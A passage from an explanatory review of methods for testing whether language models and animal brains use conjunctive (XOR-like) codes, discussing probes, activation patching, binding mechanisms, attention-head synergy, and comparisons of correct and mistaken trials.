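Probe accuracy is a poor substitute for this, because it can mislead in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens that covered the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

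*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap inside a single probe for truth. The researchers broke the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, then deleted sets of features. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. When the researchers chose features by both match and activity, deleting them flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as deleting the best-matching features.

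### Changing activations during processing

A *causal intervention* changes chosen activations while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The usual form is *activation patching*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter saves one component's activations from that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. An experimenter can also patch only the part of the activations that lies along one direction.

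To apply this to a conjunction, the experimenter first needs a task that the model can do only by combining the two contents. For example, the prompt might begin "Alice has a red cup" and then give the rule that Alice's red cups and Bob's blue cups go on the top shelf and all other cups go on the bottom shelf. It then asks where this cup goes, which depends on the XOR of owner and colour. Other prompts have the same sentence and rule but ask who owns the cup or what colour it is, which requires only one content.

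The rule should come after the sentence, because a language model's activations at the sentence's full stop can't depend on later text and so can't contain a planned answer such as "top". The experimenter should also swap the shelves in half of the prompts, so that neither shelf's name is consistently paired with one value of the XOR.

Next, the experimenter records the activations at the full stop and computes the interaction term I from the four cell averages. To remove the interaction, the experimenter adds I/4 to the activations when exactly one content is true and subtracts I/4 otherwise, which makes the averages additive. Using I/2 instead reverses the interaction. Both edits leave the average effect of each content unchanged.

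The invented layer with three activations shows what should happen. Its interaction term is (0, 0, 2), so only the third activation changes. Suppose a consumer in the next layer adds the first two activations, subtracts three times the third and compares the total with 3.5:

| Sentence | Third activation: original | Removed | Reversed | Consumer's total: original | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
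| Bob has a blue cup | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Alice has a blue cup | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Bob has a red cup | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Alice has a red cup | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

Removing the interaction puts every sentence exactly on the threshold, so the consumer does no better than chance. Reversing it makes the consumer wrong every time. Other consumers that read only the owner or only the colour from the first two activations would be unaffected. If the model uses the interaction term, it should send Alice's red cup to the wrong shelf after the reversal, but still answer "Alice" and "red" when asked about the owner and the colour. If it gets the owner wrong too, the edit has damaged more than the conjunction.

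If no answers change, the model may still have joint access, because it may combine the contents only after it has read the rule. The experimenter should therefore repeat the edit at other positions and layers before concluding anything from a negative result. However, activations after the rule may contain the planned answer, so the test relies more on the shelf exchange at those positions.

### Controls for the edit

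Any large enough change might disrupt a difficult answer without affecting an easy one. The simplest control adds and subtracts a random vector of the same length as the real edit. But later layers may be insensitive to most random directions, which would make this control easy to pass. A stricter control uses the interaction term of two other contents in the same sentences, such as the size of the cup and the day of the week, scaled to the same length. This edit should not change the model's answer about the shelf.

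The experimenter can compare the XOR edit with a natural change by patching the whole vector from "Bob has a red cup" into the run on "Alice has a red cup", which should change both the owner and the shelf. If *u* is the effect of Alice when the cup is blue, this patch changes the average activations by −(u + I/2) − I/2. The final −I/2 is the XOR edit, and the first term changes the owner. If the model chooses the shelf by reading the interaction term, the XOR edit should move the shelf answer about as far as the whole patch does.

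The edited state does not correspond to any sentence. A cup can't be Alice's and red while exactly one of those contents is true. In the table, reversing the interaction gives the third activation a value of −1, which a ReLU unit cannot output. Any edit that changes the XOR and leaves both contents alone has this problem, because the contents determine the XOR. The test therefore has to rely on how the network behaves in a state it does not normally reach.

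### Edits that work through the wrong pathway

Other kinds of edits also often push activations outside their normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods and found that all three produced activations unlike the natural ones. They call this divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the expected answer can then appear for the wrong reason. They note that divergence alone doesn't make a study's conclusions wrong.

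Makelov and colleagues built a toy network in which this happens. It copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units with the values *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it. Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, has not changed, even though the result looks like a successful edit of the network's code for its input. The patch instead used the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the second, which is normally always 0.

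They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In the task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to encode which name came first. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire layer slightly strengthened it. When they deleted the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same check on a direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so they consider edits there less prone to the problem.

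Equivalently, the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, and the edit changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs, but other researchers dispute their interpretation.

Another oddity in the residual stream figures is that patching the whole vector had a smaller effect (123.6%) than patching the trained direction alone (140.7%), even though the vector includes the component along that direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a direction trained to change the verdict on a film review had 3.0 times the effect of swapping the entire input, so the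 rest of the vector must have contributed about −2 times the full-swap effect.

Most of this excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the input, its effect fell close to that level across fourteen models. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector alongside any learned edit.

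This is a reason to calculate I from cell averages rather than train a direction to flip the shelf answer. Averages don't depend on the output, so they can't favour directions with large effects. Any silent direction should also contribute little to I, because activations that are the same in all four cells cancel out. The edited state is still unnatural, though, and a later layer might respond to it unusually.

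Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often this misleads experimenters. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt tested, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which edits depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", they trained edit directions with the pathways present, and 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through a hidden pathway.

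Measuring how far the edited activations lay from natural ones did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded genuinely. A better check was to limit each later unit to its range in natural runs with the same answer and see how much of the edit's effect remained. This worked well when the hidden pathway made individual units unusually active, but was often unreliable when only the combination of activations was unusual.

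In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their natural range. Liu and Chen trained edits at the final token in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the directions the model normally uses, and on a grammar task about 30% of the successful ones relied on out-of-range units. The danger therefore seems greatest for optimised edits, but an XOR edit should still go through the range check.

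### Binding by matching tags

The best causal evidence that language models use conjunctions comes from studies of binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B prompts in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model needs binding information, which links each person to the right country.

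Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag, or *binding ID*, to the activations for each name and country. The activations at "Alice" and "France" get one tag, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" get another. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's tag. If a country's activations are the sum of a country vector and a tag vector, subtracting the average activations for countries mentioned first from the average for countries mentioned second gives the difference between the tags.

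They estimated this difference from 500 samples. Adding it to the activations for France and subtracting it from those for Thailand should exchange the countries' tags without changing which country either one represents. They did the same for the names, and as a control they used random vectors of the same size. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original pairing:

| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
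|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors, in any of these edits | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

A score near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's city. It therefore kept the information about which countries the text mentioned and changed only which person each country was paired with. Damage is also a hard way to explain the recovery after both edits, since we would not expect two damaging edits to repair each other.

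Grant and colleagues replicated this kind of edit and found that it pushes activations off their natural distribution. But the intended state is less unnatural than in the XOR test. "France" has the second tag whenever a text mentions it second, so a vector for France with that tag is a possible state, and only the match between positions is new.

The tags also affect reasoning. In a harder task, the prompt added facts such as the favourite colour of the person living in Paris, and LLaMA-65B had to infer someone's favourite colour from their country. It scored 0.73 to 0.79. The score fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged either set of tags alone, and recovered when they exchanged both. This is some evidence that the model can use the pairing for inference as well as report it.

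*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) then traced the tags to a small set of directions that mainly encode whether an entity or attribute came first, second, third and so on. It reports that editing these directions changes which attributes the model binds to which entities.

### Several ways to retrieve a bound entity

An order tag works well for two or three pairs but not for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on lists of up to twenty groups. They patched the whole residual stream vector at the last token of the prompt from one run into another, with pairs of prompts that gave a different answer for each possible way of retrieving the entity. One of their examples uses these lists:

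| Position in list | Original prompt | Prompt that supplies the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The original prompt asks what Tim loves, and the other asks what Ann loves. If the patched vector contains Ann's position in the second list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original. If it contains the name "Ann", the model should look her up and answer "ale". If it contains a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive.

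All three mechanisms contributed to the model's answers. In Gemma-2-2B with twenty groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the model often chose a neighbouring item. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms helped it find the right one. A formula combining all three predicted the probabilities of the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional formula scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every item as equally likely.

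The result "pie" was ambiguous because the patch might have carried over the finished answer. To check this, the researchers changed the answer in the second prompt to "cod", which did not appear in the original prompt. Patching at the same layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer therefore seems to have held a pointer that the model still had to follow to get the answer. The same method could distinguish a conjunction from a planned answer in an XOR experiment.

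### Pairs in a grid

The studies so far gave each entity few attributes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used longer texts in which each entity has several. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs to the second entity and the second relation, so its position in a grid of entities and relations is (2, 2).

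A linear method could predict both numbers almost perfectly using two to five directions in the layer 15 activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at words like "Berlin". Plotted along the two most important directions, the words formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

Dai and colleagues then moved the activations for a word around this plane. They asked the model analogy questions, such as what goes with Jose as Perm goes with Sean. The score for "Berlin" was highest when the activations were in the cell for (2, 2), and fell as they moved away. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. In another test, they shifted the relation number of the example word in the question by one. As predicted, this lowered the original answer's score and raised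 the score of the answer in the next cell.

The texts were synthetic, and the researchers did not identify which components build the grid. They acknowledge that models may also bind information in other ways.

### Why a probe can miss a conjunction the model uses

These mechanisms create a problem for XOR probes. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model represents that Alice lives in France, and randomises the order of the people and countries. On the binding-ID account, the relevant activations at "France" contain the country and a tag that means "first" or "second". Since Alice is equally likely to be first or second, the tag doesn't indicate whether the person is Alice. A probe at "France" that could read only the country and the tag would do no better than chance, even though the model uses the pairing to answer questions about where Alice lives.

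A linear probe cannot reliably tell whether Alice lives in France, even when it is given the activations from "Alice" and "France" together. Alice lives in France if both words have the first tag or both have the second, which is the opposite of an XOR. If the tags are additive, a linear probe can get at most 75% of cases right. A quadratic probe could compare the tags, but its success would not show that the model compares them, whereas the tag-swapping experiments do provide evidence of this.

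In the grid, both numbers can be read at one word, but if they lie along separate directions, the code is additive. A linear probe for the XOR of "belongs to the second entity" and "belongs to the second relation" could then fail at the position where the model finds the pair. The model needs no interaction term there, because it only has to select the word that matches on both numbers, which is an AND. A conjunction can therefore guide behaviour even if the probed position has no conjunctive representation.

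The separation between positions is not complete, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe earlier work in which models gathered information about a whole group at its last entity. Their lexical mechanism also requires the answer's token to hold information about the entity in the question. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception to their account in multiple-choice questions that listed the options first. In Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, replacing activations at the end of each option was nearly enough to change which letter went with which option. The words there were the same in both prompts, so those positions must have contained both the letter and the option.

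Zhang and McCoy offer causal evidence for binding in a single vector. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Each network first compressed the sequence into one vector. When they replaced that vector with one built from their formula, which binds each number to its place in the sequence, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. So a search for joint access should include activations at single positions, but failing to find it there is only weak evidence against it until the experimenter has also tested matches between positions.

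### Synergy between attention heads

Another line of research looks for integration without choosing any contents in advance. It uses *synergy*, the information that two sources provide about a target only when someone considers them together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the approach, which divides the information that sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts:

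I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, while synergistic information is available only from both together. XOR is the standard case of pure synergy. If the owner and the colour vary independently, each alone gives 0 bits about their XOR and the two together give 1 bit. For AND, each alone gives 0.31 bits and the two together give 0.81. Under a common definition, redundancy is the smaller of the two single amounts, so 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.5 are synergistic.

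Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between attention heads. While a model wrote a 100-token response, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much synergistic information the two lengths carried about their own values at the next token, counting only information that stayed synergistic. They averaged these estimates over each head's partners and ranked the heads from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant.

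The middle layers were the most synergistic in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, while the early and late layers were mostly redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite had the same pattern when the researchers compared its expert modules instead of its heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

To test whether the synergistic heads matter, the researchers switched heads off and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. The predictions changed more when the most synergistic heads were switched off first than when heads were switched off in a random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads did. However, the synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers,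 while the randomly chosen heads came from the whole model, so some of the difference may be due to depth.

The training results were more mixed. With reinforcement learning, updating only the more synergistic half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved its math performance more than updating the redundant half or a random half, but with supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

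This is evidence that the synergistic heads are important, but it doesn't yet show joint access to two named contents. The length of a head's output is a single number that doesn't identify what the head represents, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out most of the information in the vector. The lengths of two heads' outputs could be synergistic even if the heads were handling something unrelated to, say, a cup's owner or colour.

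Sources can also be synergistic when nothing combines them. The two unconnected networks from the earlier example together have one bit of synergistic information about the XOR, but neither can use it. The heads in a language model do feed into shared later layers, but the measure compares their present lengths with their own future lengths, not with an answer that depends on both.

The estimates are open to dispute. Riedl and Rosas point out that the study covers only pairs of heads, and that researchers disagree about how to define redundancy. Outside special cases, the study's definition gives an upper bound on redundancy. Synergy equals the joint information minus the information from each head alone, plus the redundancy, so any overestimate of redundancy raises the synergy estimate by the same amount.

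Switching off a head removes everything it contributes, so a model that then fails at mathematics may have lost a conjunction, one of the contents, or some more general ability. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to ask about each content alone, as in the test with Alice's cup.

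## Comparing the conjunctive code on correct and mistaken trials

An experimenter can also look for signs that a system uses a conjunctive code by comparing its correct and mistaken trials, without editing or switching off anything. If the answers depend on the conjunctive code, that code should be weak or faulty when the system makes a mistake. The codes for the single contents should still be intact on those trials, since losing either content would be enough to explain the mistake. This evidence is weaker than that from a causal intervention, because the experimenter doesn't control which trials go wrong. Most of this evidence comes from animals and people.

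### What different failures predict

In the shelf task from the previous section, the right shelf for a cup depends on the XOR of its owner and colour. Suppose an experimenter trains linear probes for the owner, the colour and the XOR on trials with correct answers, then tests them on new trials of both kinds. These invented accuracies show what different failures would look like:

| Trials | Owner | Colour | XOR |
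|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 93% | 89% |
| Mistaken because the combining step failed | 95% | 93% | 55% |
| Mistaken because both contents faded | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| Mistaken because a later step failed | 95% | 93% | 89% |

Only a failure of the combining step produces the pattern experimenters look for. If XOR accuracy stays at 89% on mistaken trials, either the conjunctive code was intact and the error arose later, or the answer never depended on that code.

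If a network computes the XOR from two noisy readings with independent errors, the result is right when both readings are right or both are wrong. Suppose both contents fade, and the accuracy of each reading falls by 25 points, to 70% and 68%. XOR accuracy then falls by 32 points, to 0.70 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 57%, even though the combining step works perfectly. A drop in XOR accuracy therefore suggests a failure to combine the contents only if it is larger than the losses in the single contents predict.

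XOR accuracy could also drop far below 50%. In a task with two possible answers, the XOR label matches the system's answer on every correct trial and differs from it on every mistaken one. A probe that had learned to read the planned answer rather than the conjunction might therefore score 90% on correct trials and 10% on mistaken ones. But a probe for a real conjunction would produce the same scores if the system had worked out the conjunction wrongly and acted on it. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to read the code before the system can plan its answer, or vary which answer goes with which value of the XOR.

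### Mice that match a remembered colour

Kira, Safaai and colleagues made this comparison in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023). Mice ran down a virtual corridor whose walls were black or white at the start. After a delay of about 1.2 seconds, the walls became black on the left and white on the right, or the reverse. The mouse got a reward for turning towards the colour it had seen at the start, so the correct direction was the XOR of the remembered colour and the current arrangement. After two to four months of training, 17 mice chose correctly 90.5% of the time.

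The researchers imaged neurons in several areas at the back of the cortex and estimated how much information each neuron carried about each cue and about the XOR during the first second after the second cue appeared. Their model of each neuron also included the mouse's choice and running, so that activity related to these would not be mistaken for a response to the cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation and spatial memory, XOR information per cell was 86% lower on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex and part of the parietal cortex.

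On error trials, retrosplenial neurons also carried less information about the single cues, both the remembered colour (during the delay and afterwards) and the current arrangement. Fading memory could therefore explain some of the missing XOR information. To check this, Kira and colleagues compared correct and error trials with the same amount of information about the remembered colour just before the second cue appeared. The XOR information that followed was still much lower on error trials. They suggest that some mistakes come from fading memory and others from a failure to combine the remembered colour with what the mouse sees.

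They then separated the neurons that responded to only one cue from those that mixed the two, and used a nonlinear decoder to read the XOR from each group. The decoder recovered similar amounts of XOR information from the single-cue neurons on correct and error trials, with no significant difference. It recovered significantly less from the mixed neurons on error trials, and this drop was significantly larger than any change in the single-cue neurons. So on error trials, a decoder outside the brain could still combine the separate codes about as well as usual, yet the mouse turned the wrong way. We would expect this if the mouse's choice depends on its own brain combining those codes.

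The typical mixed neuron was about six times as active on one of the four trial types as on the others, so it computed something close to AND, like the single ReLU unit in the earlier example. Very few neurons responded only to the XOR.

Loss of interest could both weaken a mouse's conjunctive code and lead to mistakes, without the weak code causing the mistakes. Errors were interspersed with correct trials and took about as long, so complete disengagement is unlikely, but brief lapses of attention are still possible. Kira and colleagues call the link between mixed neurons and correct choices only suggestive, and say that establishing a causal role will require manipulating those neurons directly. They did show that silencing a large part of the retrosplenial cortex reduced accuracy to 55.8%, close to chance, but this also silenced single-cue neurons.

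### Dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of monkeys, separates single contents from their combination more cleanly. Two monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. In some blocks they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

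Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many ways of dividing the 24 conditions into "yes" and "no" a linear classifier could learn, rather than testing one XOR. In a two-by-two design, an interaction term adds only XOR and its opposite to the labellings an additive code allows, but 24 conditions have about 17 million possible labellings. The researchers defined the *dimensionality* of the neural code as the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings a classifier can learn, so the maximum is 24. They estimated that a large enough population of neurons like the ones they recorded would reach this maximum. A simulated population in which each neuron encoded only one task feature had a dimensionality below 8.

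Only the recall task produced enough errors to analyse, which left 12 conditions and 121 neurons. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones. The monkeys' neurons therefore still encoded the individual objects on error trials, but encoded fewer combinations of them.

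The researchers confirmed this by splitting each neuron's response into an additive part and an interaction. Dimensionality still differed between correct and error trials when they removed the additive part, but the difference was no longer significant when they removed the interaction. They also ruled out differences in trial count, average firing rate and single-neuron variability as explanations.

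Dimensionality covers every combination of conditions at once, so the result doesn't show which conjunction the monkeys were missing. It also doesn't establish that the monkeys used the conjunctive code. Rigotti and colleagues argue that activity unrelated to the task disturbs nonlinear mixing more than it disturbs codes for single features. If so, nonlinear mixing would weaken on any noisy trial, even when the mistake had another cause. The loss of dimensionality might then be a sensitive sign of a noisy trial and not the cause of the error.

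Not every study finds that the conjunctive code weakens on error trials. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) recorded neurons in two monkeys as they judged whether two stimuli, three seconds apart, appeared in the same place. They tested whether each neuron's location preference differed between the first and second stimulus. The average F-statistic for this interaction was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials in the prefrontal cortex, and 0.96 and 0.94 in the parietal cortex.

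This is weak evidence against the prediction. An average F-statistic near 1 is about what neurons with no interaction would produce, so there was little interaction signal that could weaken on mistaken trials. Dang and colleagues similarly note that only 8.7% of prefrontal neurons and 4.4% of parietal ones had a significant interaction. The answer also depended on whether the two locations matched, not on the interaction they measured.

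In other tasks, mistakes are associated with the loss of a single content. *Short-term memory errors are strongly associated with a drift in neural activity* reports that parietal neurons selective for direction were much less selective on error trials, and that many of the most selective neurons reversed their preference. If a conjunction involving direction also became harder to decode on these trials, the loss of direction alone might explain the difficulty.

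### Trial-by-trial strength in people

Researchers studying people usually have to record from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG), which can't isolate single neurons but can follow a code over milliseconds. In *Conjunctive Representations that Integrate Stimuli, Responses, and Rules*, Kikumoto and Mayr showed participants a cue for a rule and then a stimulus. The rule determined which response the stimulus required. They analysed data from 20 people in one experiment and 21 in another.

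The researchers measured the conjunction in two steps. First, a decoder estimated the probability of every possible combination of rule, stimulus and response at each moment of each trial. A decoder that picked up only one of these elements, such as the rule, would confuse all the combinations that share it, so each element would produce a different pattern of confusions. The researchers then modelled the decoder's probabilities as a sum of patterns for the rule, the stimulus, the response and the exact combination. The weight on the exact combination serves as the interaction term.

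People responded faster on trials with a stronger conjunction, even after Kikumoto and Mayr controlled for the strength of each feature. In the second experiment, two different rules could link the same stimulus to the same response, so the researchers could separate conjunctions that included the rule from those that did not. Each kind predicted speed independently. The researchers excluded error trials, so these results concern the speed of correct responses, not accuracy.

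Alertness could explain some of this, because an alert person might form clearer codes and also respond faster. But people were slower when only some of the features repeated on the next trial than when all of them repeated or all changed, and this slowing was greater after a trial with a strong conjunction. The strength of the separate features did not predict the slowing. General alertness would not obviously cause this specific slowing, but it makes sense if people have to take apart a combination they have just formed.

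*The role of conjunctive representations in prioritizing and selecting planned actions* (Kikumoto, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which 24 participants prepared two actions at once, one more likely to be needed than the other. A cue then showed which one to carry out. Participants made errors on 11% of trials when the likelier action was cued and 22% when the other was. In most errors, they carried out the planned action that had not been cued.

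A stronger conjunction for the likelier action predicted faster and more accurate responses when people needed that action, but slower responses and more errors when they needed the other one. A strong conjunctive code can therefore accompany mistakes if it represents the wrong action. This pattern is harder to explain by effort or alertness, which should improve performance in both cases. But the codes for the likelier action's stimulus and response also predicted performance, so the conjunction was not the only part of the plan that mattered.

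In *The Role of Conjunctive Representations in Stopping Actions*, Kikumoto, Sameshima and Mayr (2022) instead asked people to cancel a response they were already preparing. Across two experiments with 57 participants, the conjunction weakened after the stop signal. In the first experiment, its strength before the signal predicted whether people managed to stop, but the separate features did not predict this in the same way.

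The newest of these studies provides less direct evidence of a conjunction. In *Adaptive behavior is guided by integrated representations of controlled and non-controlled information*, Huang, Ritz and Jiang (2026) recorded EEG from 40 people as they named the ink colour of colour words. Some ink colours usually appeared on words with a conflicting meaning, so people could learn that those colours called for more concentration. They could also learn which response usually went with each word. The researchers reversed these patterns partway through, which helped them separate the learned associations from the colours and words themselves.

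Codes for both associations were present from about 250 to 700 milliseconds after the word appeared. When one was strong, the other tended to be strong too, and each predicted faster responses. Huang, Ritz and Jiang interpret this as initial evidence that both belong to one integrated representation of the task. But two separate codes would also rise and fall together if both depended on alertness. The researchers' comparison with shuffled data controls for correlations that the analysis creates, but not for alertness.

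The link with speed has another possible explanation. On a fast trial, most processes will be further along half a second after the stimulus, so their codes may look stronger then. Lining up the trials by when people responded would reduce this problem, and when the researchers did so, neither association significantly predicted speed. They suggest that the associations may have their effect before people begin to prepare the response.

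### Running the comparison on a language model

This test can be stricter in a language model than in an animal, because an animal can't repeat a trial with identical brain activity. In the shelf task, the model's activations at the sentence's full stop are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about the owner, the colour or the shelf. The experimenter can therefore select sentences for which the model gets the owner and colour right but the shelf wrong, and test whether the XOR is harder to read from their activations than from those for sentences where it gets all three right.

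Swapping the shelves in the rule provides another check. If the model chooses correctly under one version of the rule and incorrectly under the other, the mistake must have arisen after the full stop, because the activations at the full stop are the same in both versions. The most relevant sentences are those for which the model fails under both.

Comparing correct and mistaken trials is harder in a model than in a mouse, because the experimenter has to compare different sentences. A mouse can succeed and fail with the same two cues, but a model that always gives its most probable answer will give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. Sampling its answers at random doesn't help, since the activations before the first sampled token are identical whatever the answer is. The experimenter should therefore match the correct and mistaken sentences for vocabulary and length, and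 include equal numbers from each of the four cells. If most mistakes involved Alice's red cup, for which the XOR is false, a probe biased towards "no" would do misleadingly well on them.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. On each trial, a Llama or Qwen model was given one of four invented words and chose "left" or "right". The correct choice depended on both the word and a hidden context, and when the context switched, every correct answer reversed. A model that inferred the switch could make one mistake and then answer correctly for words it had not yet been given in the new context. Zeng and Wang compared sessions in which models did this reliably with sessions in which they did not.

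Linear probes distinguished the words about equally well in both kinds of session, with accuracies of 99.4% and 99.2%. Accuracy for the context was higher in successful sessions, at 86.2% against 78.8%. The change between contexts also had a more consistent direction across words in successful sessions, with an average cosine of 0.495 against 0.407. By the formula in the earlier section on incidental mixing, the interaction between word and context was about 34% of the variance due to context in successful sessions and 42% in unsuccessful ones. This conversion is rough because noise also lowers the cosine, but it suggests that the code was more additive in successful sessions.

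The result seems to go against the prediction, but failure in this task often means that the model hasn't worked out the context, which is one of the two contents. Such a failure therefore resembles the row of the invented table where the contents fade. An additive code also has a clear advantage in this task. Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, contrasts task representations made of reusable parts with integrated ones specific to a task and context, and notes that reusable parts make it easier to assemble new tasks. If the context has the same code for every word, feedback about one word can guide the answer for another. The model still has to combine word and context to choose a side, but it could do so in a later layer.

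Zeng and Wang also trained models to make these directions more parallel, without training them to predict text from the task. The share of successful sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. A conjunctive code at a given layer can therefore be weaker when the model does better, even on a task whose answers depend on a conjunction.

Correct and mistaken trials differ inside language models in ways that need not involve the conjunction, as two studies that didn't involve conjunctions show. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a set of attention heads involved in carrying out tasks was more active on prompts that models answered correctly, a difference that could affect many codes at once. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), linear probes for whether an answer was correct ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 80% to 97% of the time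 across 11 models. An experimenter should therefore check that such differences don't affect the XOR probe.

A difference between correct and mistaken trials may also have no effect on the answer. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) identifies features whose activity differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. Suppressing most of the features related only to incorrectness barely changed accuracy. Conversely, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that models correctly answered 28.7% to 39.5% of questions about common misconceptions, while a method that scored the answers by a direction in the activations got 72% to 81% right. This suggests that a code can remain readable when the model fails to use it, as in the last row of the invented table.

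The animal results also come from tasks that required the conjunction. Kira and colleagues imaged a separate group of mice that ran through the same maze and saw the same cues, but received a reward without having to choose a direction. These mice had far less XOR information, and their few mixed neurons combined the cues mostly additively. LLaMA-2-13B, by contrast, had a readable code for has_alice XOR has_not even though no task required it, so there were no correct and mistaken trials to compare. An experimenter could create some by adding a rule that depends on this XOR, but a model that saw the rule first might build a new code to follow it. If the rule came after the statement, the model would have formed any conjunctive code at the full stop without knowing about the task, and the experimenter could test whether that code was weaker before mistakes.

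## When conjunctive codes and reports come apart

An experimenter can probe a system for a conjunctive code and also ask it a question that depends on both contents. There are four possible results:

| | System reports the conjunction correctly | System fails to report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe finds a conjunctive code** | The tests agree | Code without report |
| **Probe finds none** | Report without a code at the probed site | The tests agree |

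As with mistaken trials, a failure to report is informative about joint access only if the system can report each content separately.

### Colour and orientation in the visual cortex

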